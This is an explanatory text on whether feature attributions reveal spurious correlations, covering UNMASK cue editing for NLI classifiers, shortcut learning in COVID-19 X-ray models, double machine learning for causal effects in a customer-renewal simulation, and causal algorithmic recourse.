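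In all three conditions, the watermarked area received about twice the average importance when the mark was present and about the average when it was absent. Depending on the method, the presence of the mark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this measure. Whether the network had learned the mark as a clue or as an uninformative decoration accounted for only 2% or 3%. A simple edge-detecting filter, which uses no network, produced similar pictures. When Clark and colleagues reversed the brightness code, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, Gradient SHAP gave the watermarked area less importance instead of more, although the images themselves were the same.

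Some of that importance may be justified, because the watermark did affect the output of networks trained without it. They scored 87% when half of the test photographs had watermarks and 90% when none did. The first two conditions give a cleaner comparison, because both sets of networks had seen watermarks in training. In that comparison, the methods barely distinguished watermarks that were a clue to the answer from watermarks that were not. The study used a single type of network and each method's default settings, and it did not measure how much importance the animals themselves received. It also provides little evidence about exact Shapley values for a table with a few columns, where the arithmetic above applies. For images, a bright patch over a watermark is weak evidence that the network learned to use it as a clue, because the patch looks almost the same for networks whose training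 data contained no such clue.

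## Testing whether a model relies on a spurious correlation

A more direct way to test whether a network uses a watermark is to remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. In a table of patient data, the equivalent test only requires changing the value in one column. Text and images have no such columns, so the tester has to choose a cue to suspect (any recognisable pattern in an input, such as a word in a sentence or a tag in the corner of an X-ray), find inputs that contain it, and remove it without changing anything else.

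The procedure has five steps:

1. List the cues that the model might be using.
2. Test whether each cue is associated with a label, the correct answer recorded for a training example.
3. Look at examples where the cue suggests one label and the correct answer is another, and check whether the model tends to follow the cue.
4. Edit the cue out of individual inputs without changing the correct answer.
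5. Measure how much the prediction changes.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates all five steps for text classifiers. Its main example is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from the late 2010s, on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. They chose such old models because earlier research had already established which cues each one uses, so they could check their results against those findings.

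### Finding cues associated with a label

GPT-4o receives batches of training pairs without their labels and generates candidate cues, each with a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. For one cue, the code returns true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negation words, such as "never", "not" or "don't". The code gives the cue an exact definition, but the definition can still be a poor one. The negation code is case-sensitive, so it misses "Never" at the start of a sentence, though anyone who reads the code can see this.

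GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. Ravuru and Srivastava ran these on 5,000 training pairs, balanced across the three labels, and calculated odds ratios. Negation words appeared in 31.6% of contradictions and, as their other figures imply, in about 14% of other pairs. The odds ratio is therefore about

(0.316 / 0.684) ÷ (0.14 / 0.86) ≈ 2.8

The paper's more exact figure is 2.86. Its introduction gives this as the odds ratio of the word "never" for contradiction, but its tables show that it is the odds ratio for the whole list of 21 words.

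Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an imbalance at least this large if the cue and the label were unrelated. With 172 cues and three labels there are 516 tests, so at the usual 5% threshold about 26 could succeed by chance even if no cue was associated with anything. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the 516 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

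p<sub>(k)</sub> ≤ 0.05 × k / 516

It accepts the k smallest p-values, limiting the expected share of false discoveries among them to 5%. The largest p-value accepted here was 0.00399. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this first round on 70% of the pairs and kept a cue only if the association was still significant in the other 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5. They then dropped cues that largely coincided with others and kept the ten that scored highest on a combination of strength, frequency and precision.

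### Editing a cue out

So far, all of this concerns the training data. To test whether a model relies on a cue, Ravuru and Srivastava take the pairs that contain the cue but whose label differs from the one the cue suggests. For negation, these are pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. The cue passes if the model labels these pairs as contradictions more often than it does pairs without the cue. All ten cues passed for both models.

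A model may make more mistakes on pairs that contain the cue without relying on the cue, because those pairs may differ from others in other ways. For example, neutral pairs containing "never" may be closer to real contradictions than most neutral pairs, so a model that judged only the meaning would also make more mistakes on them.

The test compares each sentence pair with an edited version that lacks the cue. GPT-4o rewrites the pair to remove the cue while keeping the relation between the sentences, and a line of Python checks that the cue is gone. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, then classifies the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If its answer differs from the intended one, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again, up to three times. In one example, the premise says that temples in Nepal may take the form of a pagoda. The original hypothesis contradicts this by saying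 that "no one" knows the construction style, and the edited version still contradicts it by saying that the style is "unknown".

The effect of an edit is the change in the probability that the model gives to the suspected label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

Ravuru and Srivastava test whether a model relies on a cue by editing texts and measuring the change in the model's predicted probability. (The formula printed in their paper subtracts the edited text's probability from itself, which would always give zero.) For negation, the probability of contradiction fell by 7.9 percentage points on average. A paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the changes and n is the number of pairs. Each text is compared with its own edited version, so differences between texts don't affect the result. For one of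 the trained BERT models, 421 pairs gave t = −5.75, which would be extremely unlikely if the edits made no difference. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as confirmed if the average fall exceeds 3 points and the p-value is below 0.01.

### What the edits showed

They confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same verdicts in three training runs of each model.

| Cue | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
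|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| They share over half the shorter one's words | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all their words are shared | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
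| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | Yes | No |
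| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | No | No |

For the three cues confirmed only for BERT, the changes shown are BERT's, since RoBERTa's were smaller than 3 points. The ten cues represent only about three shortcuts, because three describe shared words, six describe negation or absolute words, and one describes length.

The cue with the strongest association, in the last row, failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a high odds ratio does not guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but this cue is poor evidence for it. The average fall was nearly the same as for negation, but only 27 edited pairs were available, against 421 for negation. They calculate that a test this small would detect an effect of the observed size only 34% of the time. Repeating the test in three training runs adds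 little, because every run used the same 27 pairs. The result leaves open whether BERT relies on the cue.

They also applied the method to classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The cues were words such as "superb" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of around 5. None of the 13 cues with enough examples passed, and the average changes were below one point. The edits had to keep a positive review positive, so the rest of the text still expressed approval, and a competent classifier should give the same answer. The test therefore shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words when others conveyed the same opinion, not that it ignores them.

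If the MNLI models rely on shared words, they should fail on pairs such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The HANS test set contains many such pairs, and BERT scored 52.4% on it, barely better than guessing. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT together with a small model that was given only the cues, so that learning the cues did less to reduce BERT's training error. They also gave extra weight to uncommon combinations of cue and label. BERT's score on HANS rose by 12.58 points to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI itself fell little. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

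Most of this gain may have been possible without the edits. With a simpler form of retraining, BERT scored 63.8% on HANS when the confirmed cues were used, and 60.5% when the cues were single words associated with a label, with no test of whether BERT relied on them. The 60.5% figure comes from a single training run, and results varied considerably between runs.

### Where edits can mislead

If an edit changes the correct answer, the prediction should change too. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that five no longer clearly had the original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If 10% of edits changed the correct label, and the model's probability for the original label fell from 100% to 0% each time, the average would fall by 10 points even if the model did not rely on the cue. That is more than the change for most of the negation cues, but less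 than the change for shared words. Because the reviewer checked only 50 edits, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%.

The failures were mild, so they probably changed the average much less than this. The RoBERTa results are more reassuring, because Ravuru and Srivastava tested it on the same edits. When they removed "no" or "none" from hypotheses whose premise contained a word like "there" or "is", BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 6.8 points and RoBERTa's hardly changed. If the edits had changed the meaning, both models should have been affected. This argument doesn't work for cues confirmed in both models. A control would help, such as edits that change just as many words but leave the cue in place.

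Edits can also remove too little. In the edited sentence about Nepal, temples "cannot" use the pagoda form. "Cannot" is a negation but isn't one of the 21 words, so the Python line counts the cue as removed. If BERT responds to negation in general, the measured effect is too small.

Another difficulty is that GPT-4o by default removes every suspected cue it can from a text at once. The Nepal edit removed four cues, and its effect counts towards each of them. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe Δp as an upper limit on what each cue contributes, which holds only if the other cues push the prediction in the same direction. They ran a stricter test on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, by removing one cue and keeping the rest. All ten cues had passed when removed together, but interjections failed for BERT when removed alone.

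The CivilComments results also show that a model's reliance on a cue doesn't make the cue spurious. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of toxicity by 67 points, but an insult is a good reason to call a comment toxic. Removing mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation lowered it by 43 to 52 points, though such mentions are not a good reason to call a comment toxic. Since the edits cannot distinguish these cases, somebody who understands the task has to decide which cues a good model should use.

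Finally, the method tests only cues that someone has listed. Each cue has to fit into a line of code, which rules out most cues about topic and style. On CivilComments, the cues covered six of the eight groups of people marked in the data but missed "male" and "female". In one part of a separate collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate cues was significantly associated with the preferred answer. Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether no such cue existed or their code could not express it.

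### Whether attributions would have been enough

Attributions can be computed without first naming a cue, so they seem to avoid this limitation. The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

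"Why Should I Trust You?" describes an experiment in which 27 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies. The classifier got two images wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME explanations that highlighted the snow.

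| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but under easy conditions. Snow is visible and simple to name, and nearly half of the students had thought of it before seeing the explanations. The study also had no sound classifier for comparison, so it could not show whether explanations would have made students suspicious of a good model too.

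A larger experiment in the same paper compared two versions of a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first was 94.0% accurate on posts but only 57.3% accurate on new web pages, because it had learned to rely on author names and message headers. The second, trained without many of these words, scored 88.6% on posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd workers who saw explanations of both usually chose the second, which worked better on new pages, even though it was less accurate on the posts. They knew about religion but not machine learning, which was enough to see that an author's name has little to do with the subject.

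Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. The images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. To establish which networks relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classed a network as spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the planted cue, and as normal if fewer than 10% did, whichever cue was added.

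Adebayo and colleagues then compared attribution maps from the spurious and normal networks, using a visual similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. On hand X-rays with a tag, the spurious networks' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 when compared with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. But the normal networks' maps also scored 0.46 to 0.61, although those networks did not rely on the tag. On the dog photographs, one method's maps resembled the ideal map slightly more for normal networks (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). This agrees with the watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues. The maps did poorly on the blurred background even when Adebayo and colleagues knew to look for it.

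They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants saw attribution maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and some saw scores for named concepts, such as stripes. A control group saw only the predictions. Half of the study's conditions included a warning about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

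| Shown to participants | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Judging by the median responses, attribution maps made people less willing to recommend the spurious model but left them undecided. Only people who received both a warning and concept scores rejected it, and those scores require someone to have named the concept beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, which is stronger than these medians support.

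Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence that people cannot see. For each planted cue, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on images of simple shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to predict from an explanation which type of network it came from, and tested it on 60 new networks. Guessing would be right half the time. With attribution maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and at least 98% on the other. On the second set, it did almost as well with images that lacked the cue and did not belong to the affected class, even though a person would see nothing unusual in their maps.

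This shows that the maps contain information about spurious training, but it doesn't offer a way to find an unknown cue. Cardozo and colleagues trained the classifier on 140 networks whose status they already knew, and did so separately for each cue. Anyone able to do that could test for the cue directly by editing images. The two studies are compatible because one measures what people notice and the other measures what a trained classifier can extract.

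More recent tests have mixed results. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted a cough in recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The explanations located the cough well, scoring 0.92 on a scale where chance is 0.5. But in the example shown, the explanations for a model trained on clean recordings also gave the cough some importance. The paper suggests that the cough may really have affected that model, whose training data probably contained very few coughs.

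*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a case in which a map of the test image is of little use. A network learned to recognise sheep by a patch added to their training photographs, so it often misclassified sheep without the patch as cows. A map of one of these misclassified photographs cannot highlight the missing patch. The paper instead traces the prediction back to regions of the training images, where the patch appears.

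Attributions are more useful for suggesting possible spurious correlations than for confirming them. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) describes a method that sorts many attribution maps into clusters and looks for unusual clusters. This has revealed, for instance, that a classifier recognised horses by photographers' watermarks. A person still has to judge whether an unusual cluster is a fault. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeats an older criticism that heatmaps often describe a model's behaviour without providing a falsifiable claim. Editing the image can refute a claim such as "the network relies on this watermark".

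### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) combined both approaches on a real medical problem. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues built a similar dataset from 408 positive images, collected from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly.

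Their networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. This suggested that the networks relied on a shortcut, but didn't show which one. The same drop appeared with simpler networks, and when X-rays were counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues used attribution maps to find candidate spurious features. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. They also trained a generative network to make negative images look positive and positive images look negative. The network altered the lungs in medically plausible ways, but often added or removed the letters too.

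They then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image, dividing the odds by nearly 300, and rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying them by about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the letters did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. This control addresses the possibility that any change to the image would have had the same effect. The text edits in UNMASK lacked such a control. However, these figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the letters can have a very large effect, but not how large the effect usually is.

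A good result at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts either. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise, at other hospitals, a patient's sex and whether the X-ray passed through the body from front to back or the reverse. If these features correlate with the disease at both the original and the new hospital, a network can rely on them and still perform well at the new one.

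Examining the data alone can reveal such risks before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast separated positive from negative images in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This check corresponds to the association step for text. It shows that a shortcut is available, but only testing the model can show whether it relies on that shortcut.

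Swapping letters is easy because they occupy a small rectangle. Other cues, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken, affect the whole image, and researchers now use generative models to change them. *RoentMod* (2025) adds signs of a disease to real chest X-rays, so researchers can check whether a model uses one condition as a stand-in for another. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) generates versions of an X-ray as it might have looked from the other direction, and reports that such images can help detect shortcuts in a diagnostic model.

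The generator then becomes another source of error. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) warns that it can be hard to tell whether an altered image reflects the classifier, what the generator has learned about typical images, or a by-product of the search for an edit. For example, when Xing and colleagues changed the direction of the X-ray, a separate classifier recognised the new direction in 99.6% of the images. The edit should not have affected fluid around the lungs, but a classifier for that fluid matched the original record in only 72.6%. Some of these mismatches are probably the classifier's mistakes. In others, the edit may have changed the signs of disease, and a change in a diagnostic model's prediction would then be justified.

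## Working out whether changing a feature would change the real outcome

Swapping the letters on an X-ray changes the model's prediction but not the patient's lungs. Someone who wants to change the outcome itself, such as a company trying to keep its customers, needs either an experiment or existing data combined with assumptions about what causes what.

### Why customers renew

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a worked example in the SHAP software's documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product, so they knew every cause of renewal. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, to predict from eight features whether a customer would renew. The features with the largest Shapley values were the discount offered, advertising spending on the customer and the number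 of bugs the customer reported. It looked odd that reporting more bugs raised the predicted chance of renewal and that a larger discount lowered it.

Neither pattern is a problem for a finance department that only wants to forecast revenue, because both hold in the data. They become a problem when another team uses the same model to decide how to keep customers, because the patterns seem to imply that more bugs and smaller discounts would help.

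The causal graph that explains the patterns contains two variables the company does not measure: how much a customer needs the product and how many bugs she encounters. Customers with greater need use the product more, report more of the bugs they encounter and renew more often. They also get smaller discounts, because the sales staff save large ones for customers who seem likely to leave. Heavy users encounter more bugs, which makes them slightly less likely to renew, but reporting a bug has no effect on renewal. Heavy use and recent upgrades both lead to more advertising and more renewals. Sales calls affect renewal directly, and also indirectly by leading to further interactions with the customer and increasing her need. Advertising has no effect on any other variable in the graph, and the economy affects only renewal.

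| Feature | Attribution | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | Positive, about the same size |
| Advertising | Positive | None |
| Sales calls | Positive | Positive, but larger |
| Discount | Negative | Positive, but small |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None |

In the simulation's code, discounts make renewal more likely, but they can look harmful because customers with less need get larger ones. One extra unit of need, about one standard deviation, adds 1.26 to the log odds of renewal. Raising the discount from zero to the maximum of 50% adds only 0.175. Customers with a need of +1 get an average discount of 19%, and those with a need of −1 get 31%. Compared with the first group, the second group's extra 12 points of discount add 0.04 to their log odds, but their lower need subtracts 2.52.

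### An independent feature

The attribution for the economy is right because the simulation draws the economy independently of everything else, so it is not correlated with the other features and no hidden variable affects both it and renewal. Dillon and colleagues check for correlation by grouping features that carry overlapping information about renewal, and the economy is not grouped with any other feature. No such check exists for hidden variables, so ruling them out depends on knowledge of the business. Dillon and colleagues add that features this independent are uncommon unless the data include an experiment.

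### Advertising and measured confounders

Advertising looks like a cause because the model uses it as a stand-in for two real causes, usage and recent upgrades. XGBoost is biased towards simple models, so it tends to use one feature in place of two if the predictions are about as good. This error is more dangerous than the one about bugs because nobody would be surprised to hear that advertising works. The company might discover the mistake only after spending more on advertising.

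The company has measured both confounders, so it can compare customers who are alike in usage and upgrades but received different amounts of advertising. Double machine learning is a way to do this without assuming that the confounders act in a simple, linear fashion. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, explain it with the model

Y = θD + g(X) + ε

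Here Y is the outcome, D is the feature of interest and X contains the confounders. The function g can have any shape, ε is noise, and θ is the effect of one more unit of D. The method has five steps:

1. Split the data at random into several parts, say five.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, train one model to predict Y from X and another to predict D from X.
3. In the part set aside, subtract the predictions from the actual values. This leaves the residuals Ỹ and D̃, the variation that the confounders do not predict.
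4. Repeat this for each part, then regress one residual on the other: θ̂ = Σ D̃<sub>i</sub>Ỹ<sub>i</sub> / Σ D̃<sub>i</sub>².
5. Calculate a standard error for θ̂ from the same residuals.

Suppose there are four equally large groups of customers. Light users received $1 or $3 of advertising, and 40% renewed in either case. Heavy users received $5 or $7, and 80% renewed in either case. A regression that ignores usage gives an estimate of 8 percentage points more renewals per dollar of advertising. To adjust for usage, we subtract the light users' averages from their advertising and renewal figures, and the heavy users' averages from theirs. The advertising residuals are −1, +1, −1 and +1, and the renewal residuals are all zero, so the estimated effect of advertising, θ̂, is 0.

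Predicting both advertising and the outcome from the confounders, then comparing the residuals, makes the bias depend on products of the prediction errors, so errors of about 0.1 lead to a bias of about 0.01. If only the outcome were predicted and its residuals were compared with advertising itself, any prediction error correlated with advertising would directly bias the estimate. Researchers also split the data, which they call cross-fitting, because a flexible model partly memorises the cases it was trained on, and this distorts the residuals for those cases.

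Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to advertising, with the other seven features as X, and found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). Advertising has no effect in this simulation, but a high p-value does not prove that. A customer who uses the product on half of all days and has had no recent upgrade gets between 0.45 and 0.495 units of advertising. With so little variation left after adjustment, the method could easily miss a modest effect. Ahrens and colleagues state the general condition, which they call overlap, for a treatment that people either get or do not get. Among people with any given values of X, some must get the treatment and some must not.

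They also require unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same X, treatment is as good as random. Double machine learning assumes this and cannot test it. Its results can also depend on the models used in step 2. Ahrens and colleagues re-examined a study of an online job market that estimated how pay affects how quickly a job is filled, adjusting for the text of the job descriptions. Different reasonable models gave estimates far enough apart to change the economic conclusion. An analyst should therefore try several models and report how well each one predicts Y and D.

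### Sales calls and their consequences

Each sales call in the simulation adds about 0.27 to the log odds of renewal. Of this, 0.035 is direct, 0.105 comes through further interactions and nearly all the rest comes through greater need. XGBoost had both calls and interactions as inputs, so it attributed much of the calls' effect to interactions. Double machine learning makes a similar mistake if X includes interactions, because it then compares customers with the same number of interactions and leaves out the 0.105, about 40% of the total.

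Dillon and colleagues recommend leaving the interactions feature out of the model. When they trained a model on sales calls alone, its attributions came closer to the true effect. This works only because the simulation assigns calls at random. Real sales staff choose whom to call, so an analyst would have to adjust for whatever guides that choice. Adjusting for usage or discounts would also hide part of the effect, because calls increase need, which influences both.

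### Discounts and an unmeasured confounder

Double machine learning fails for discounts. After adjusting for the other seven features, Dillon and colleagues still estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is positive. Usage and bug reports only partly measure a customer's need, and the unmeasured part still links large discounts to lost customers. More data would not help, but an analyst can calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn a result.

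### Choosing what to adjust for

Whether to adjust for a variable depends on its place in the causal graph.

| Place in the graph | Example | Adjust? |
|---|---|---|
| Causes both the feature and the outcome | Usage, for the effect of advertising | Yes |
| Lies between the feature and the outcome | Interactions, for the effect of sales calls | No, unless only the direct effect matters |
| Is a common effect of the feature and another cause of the outcome | Bugs reported, for the effect of bugs encountered | No |
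| Results from the outcome | A locked account, for the causes of fraud | No |
| Affects only the outcome | The economy, for the effect of discounts | Optional; it can make the estimate more precise |
| Affects the outcome only through the feature | A random component of the discount | No |

Dillon and colleagues suggest that when an analyst is unsure whether to adjust for a variable, adjusting is usually safer. They argue that unnecessary adjustment tends to hide real effects, while too little adjustment tends to produce false ones. This advice is doubtful, because adjusting for a collider can also produce a false effect.

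Their own simulation contains an example. Suppose the company found a way to count the bugs that customers encounter. Among customers with the same usage, that number is random, so adjusting for usage is enough to find its effect on renewal. But if the analyst also adjusts for bugs reported, they are comparing customers who reported the same number. Those who encountered more bugs must have reported a smaller share of them, which suggests that they need the product less. That lower need also makes them less likely to renew, so the bugs look more harmful than they are.

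A consequence of the outcome can also look like a cause, as low blood pressure did in the sepsis example. In simulated fraud data, *Causal Pitfalls of Feature Attributions in Financial Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that attribution methods often gave substantial weight to events that follow a fraud, such as a locked account. These events may help detect fraud, but preventing them would not stop the fraud that led to them.

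### Experiments and natural experiments

The most reliable way to find the effect of discounts is to assign them at random. Customers with large and small discounts would then have the same need on average, so the company could compare their renewal rates without even knowing that need matters.

When a full experiment is impossible, part of the variation in a feature may still be random, and an instrument can make use of it. An instrument is a variable that changes the feature, shares no causes with the outcome and affects the outcome only through the feature. Dillon and colleagues give the example of emailing randomly chosen customers to encourage them to try a new product feature. Suppose the email raises the share who try it from 20% to 30%, and the renewal rate from 60% to 61%. If the email affects renewal only by getting people to try the product feature, the 10-point rise in use caused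 the 1-point rise in renewal. Trying it therefore raises the chance of renewal by 1/10, or 10 percentage points, on average among the customers whom the email persuaded. Other customers may respond differently. The estimate is too high if the email also reminded people to renew.

Instruments also work with double machine learning. The analyst predicts the instrument Z from X as well, and the formula becomes

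θ̂ = Σ Z̃<sub>i</sub>Ỹ<sub>i</sub> / Σ Z̃<sub>i</sub>D̃<sub>i</sub>

Ahrens and colleagues show how much cross-fitting matters when estimating an effect with instruments. They simulated 1,000 datasets in which the true effect was zero and only six of 200 instruments influenced the feature. Without cross-fitting, a method based on decision trees estimated an effect of 0.37 on average, and none of its 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average estimate was −0.02 and 95.9% of the intervals contained zero.

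Part of every discount in the renewal simulation is a random number, which could serve as an instrument. If the company recorded that number, it could estimate the true effect of discounts without measuring need. Adjusting for the number would be a mistake, because that would remove the random part of the discount and leave the part that depends on need.

Other natural experiments rely on rules or timing. If only customers who bring in more than $5,000 a month qualify for a service, those just above and just below the cutoff should be similar, so a jump in renewals at the cutoff suggests that the service increases renewals. This method, called regression discontinuity, provides no direct evidence about customers far from the cutoff. If a company introduces a service in one region before another, an analyst can compare how renewals change in the two regions. This comparison, called difference-in-differences,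 assumes that renewals in both regions would have followed the same trend without the service.

### Advice to people who were refused

Explanations often take the form of advice, such as "With a higher income you would have got the loan." Researchers use the term "algorithmic recourse" for the steps that would reverse an unfavourable decision. The usual method is to search for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would alter the decision.

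Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that this ignores how one change in a person's life leads to others. Their example is an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The bank lends if

salary + 5 × balance ≥ $225,000

Her score is $200,000. The usual method would tell her to raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000. But suppose people in her position save 30% of their salary, so that

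balance = 0.3 × salary + U

where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. Karimi and colleagues work out the effect of a raise in three steps, which follow Pearl's method for counterfactuals:

1. Find her personal U from the facts: 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set her salary to a new value, say $85,000.
3. Recalculate the rest: her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

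Her new score is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough. Following the advice to reach $100,000 would have required a raise of $25,000.

Advice can fail if it ignores how changing one feature affects others. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who are told to move a rice paddy uphill to improve the predicted yield. Higher ground is also colder, so the prediction may not improve.

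Karimi and colleagues tested their method on German credit data. The usual method advised a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 to wait six years. Theirs advised him to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which they scored as 42% less effort. For 50 refused applicants, the usual advice took 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. The direction of this result was certain in advance, because they prove that their method never requires more effort than the usual one if the causal model is correct, and they calculated the effort from that same model. They assumed the causal graph and that there were no hidden confounders, and estimated the graph's equations from the data.

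### Changing the decision without changing the outcome

The bank's formula only predicts who will repay. An applicant could raise her balance to $30,000 by borrowing $5,000 from a relative. The bank would then approve her bank loan, but she would be no more likely to repay it.

A small example shows the consequences. Suppose half of all applicants are careful with money and half are not. Among the careful ones, 90% have a large balance and 95% repay. Among the others, 20% have a large balance and 60% repay. Within each group, the balance makes no difference to repayment. The repayment rates are then:

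- Large balance: (0.45 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.60) / 0.55 = 89%
- Small balance: (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60) / 0.45 = 64%

A bank that requires an 80% chance of repayment will lend only to people with a large balance. It can truthfully tell a refused applicant, "With a larger balance you would have got the loan." If she raises her balance by borrowing from a relative, her predicted chance of repayment rises from 64% to 89%, but her real chance is still at most 64%.

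*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) proposed recommending only actions that improve both the prediction and the outcome. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) developed the idea further, using the example of a hospital that screens visitors for COVID-19 by their symptoms. Cough drops might get a visitor past the screening, but they would not affect whether she is infected, whereas vaccination could. The ICR method selects the easiest action that makes a good outcome likely enough, and considers only changes to causes of that outcome.

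König and colleagues compared this method with the usual one and with that of Karimi and colleagues on four simulated datasets. On the three datasets where some features were effects of the outcome rather than causes, the two older methods improved the outcome for almost nobody. In one of these, about programming skill, their only advice to applicants was to improve their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code, for instance by making more commits (recorded changes to code). The new method's advice was to get a degree or gain experience. Its advice took more effort to follow, but it remained valid more often when the researchers retrained the prediction model. These results assume correct causal knowledge, which the simulations supplied.

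Someone who wants to challenge a decision still needs to know what the model relied on. In König and colleagues' example, the model used a woman's country of origin, which raised her predicted risk of infection.

Advice can also stop working if everyone follows it. If every refused applicant in the bank example borrowed from a relative, all applicants would have a large balance, and 77.5% of them would repay. A model trained on these applicants would predict a 77.5% chance of repayment for everyone. That is below the bank's threshold, so the bank would refuse them all, including the careful people it used to accept.

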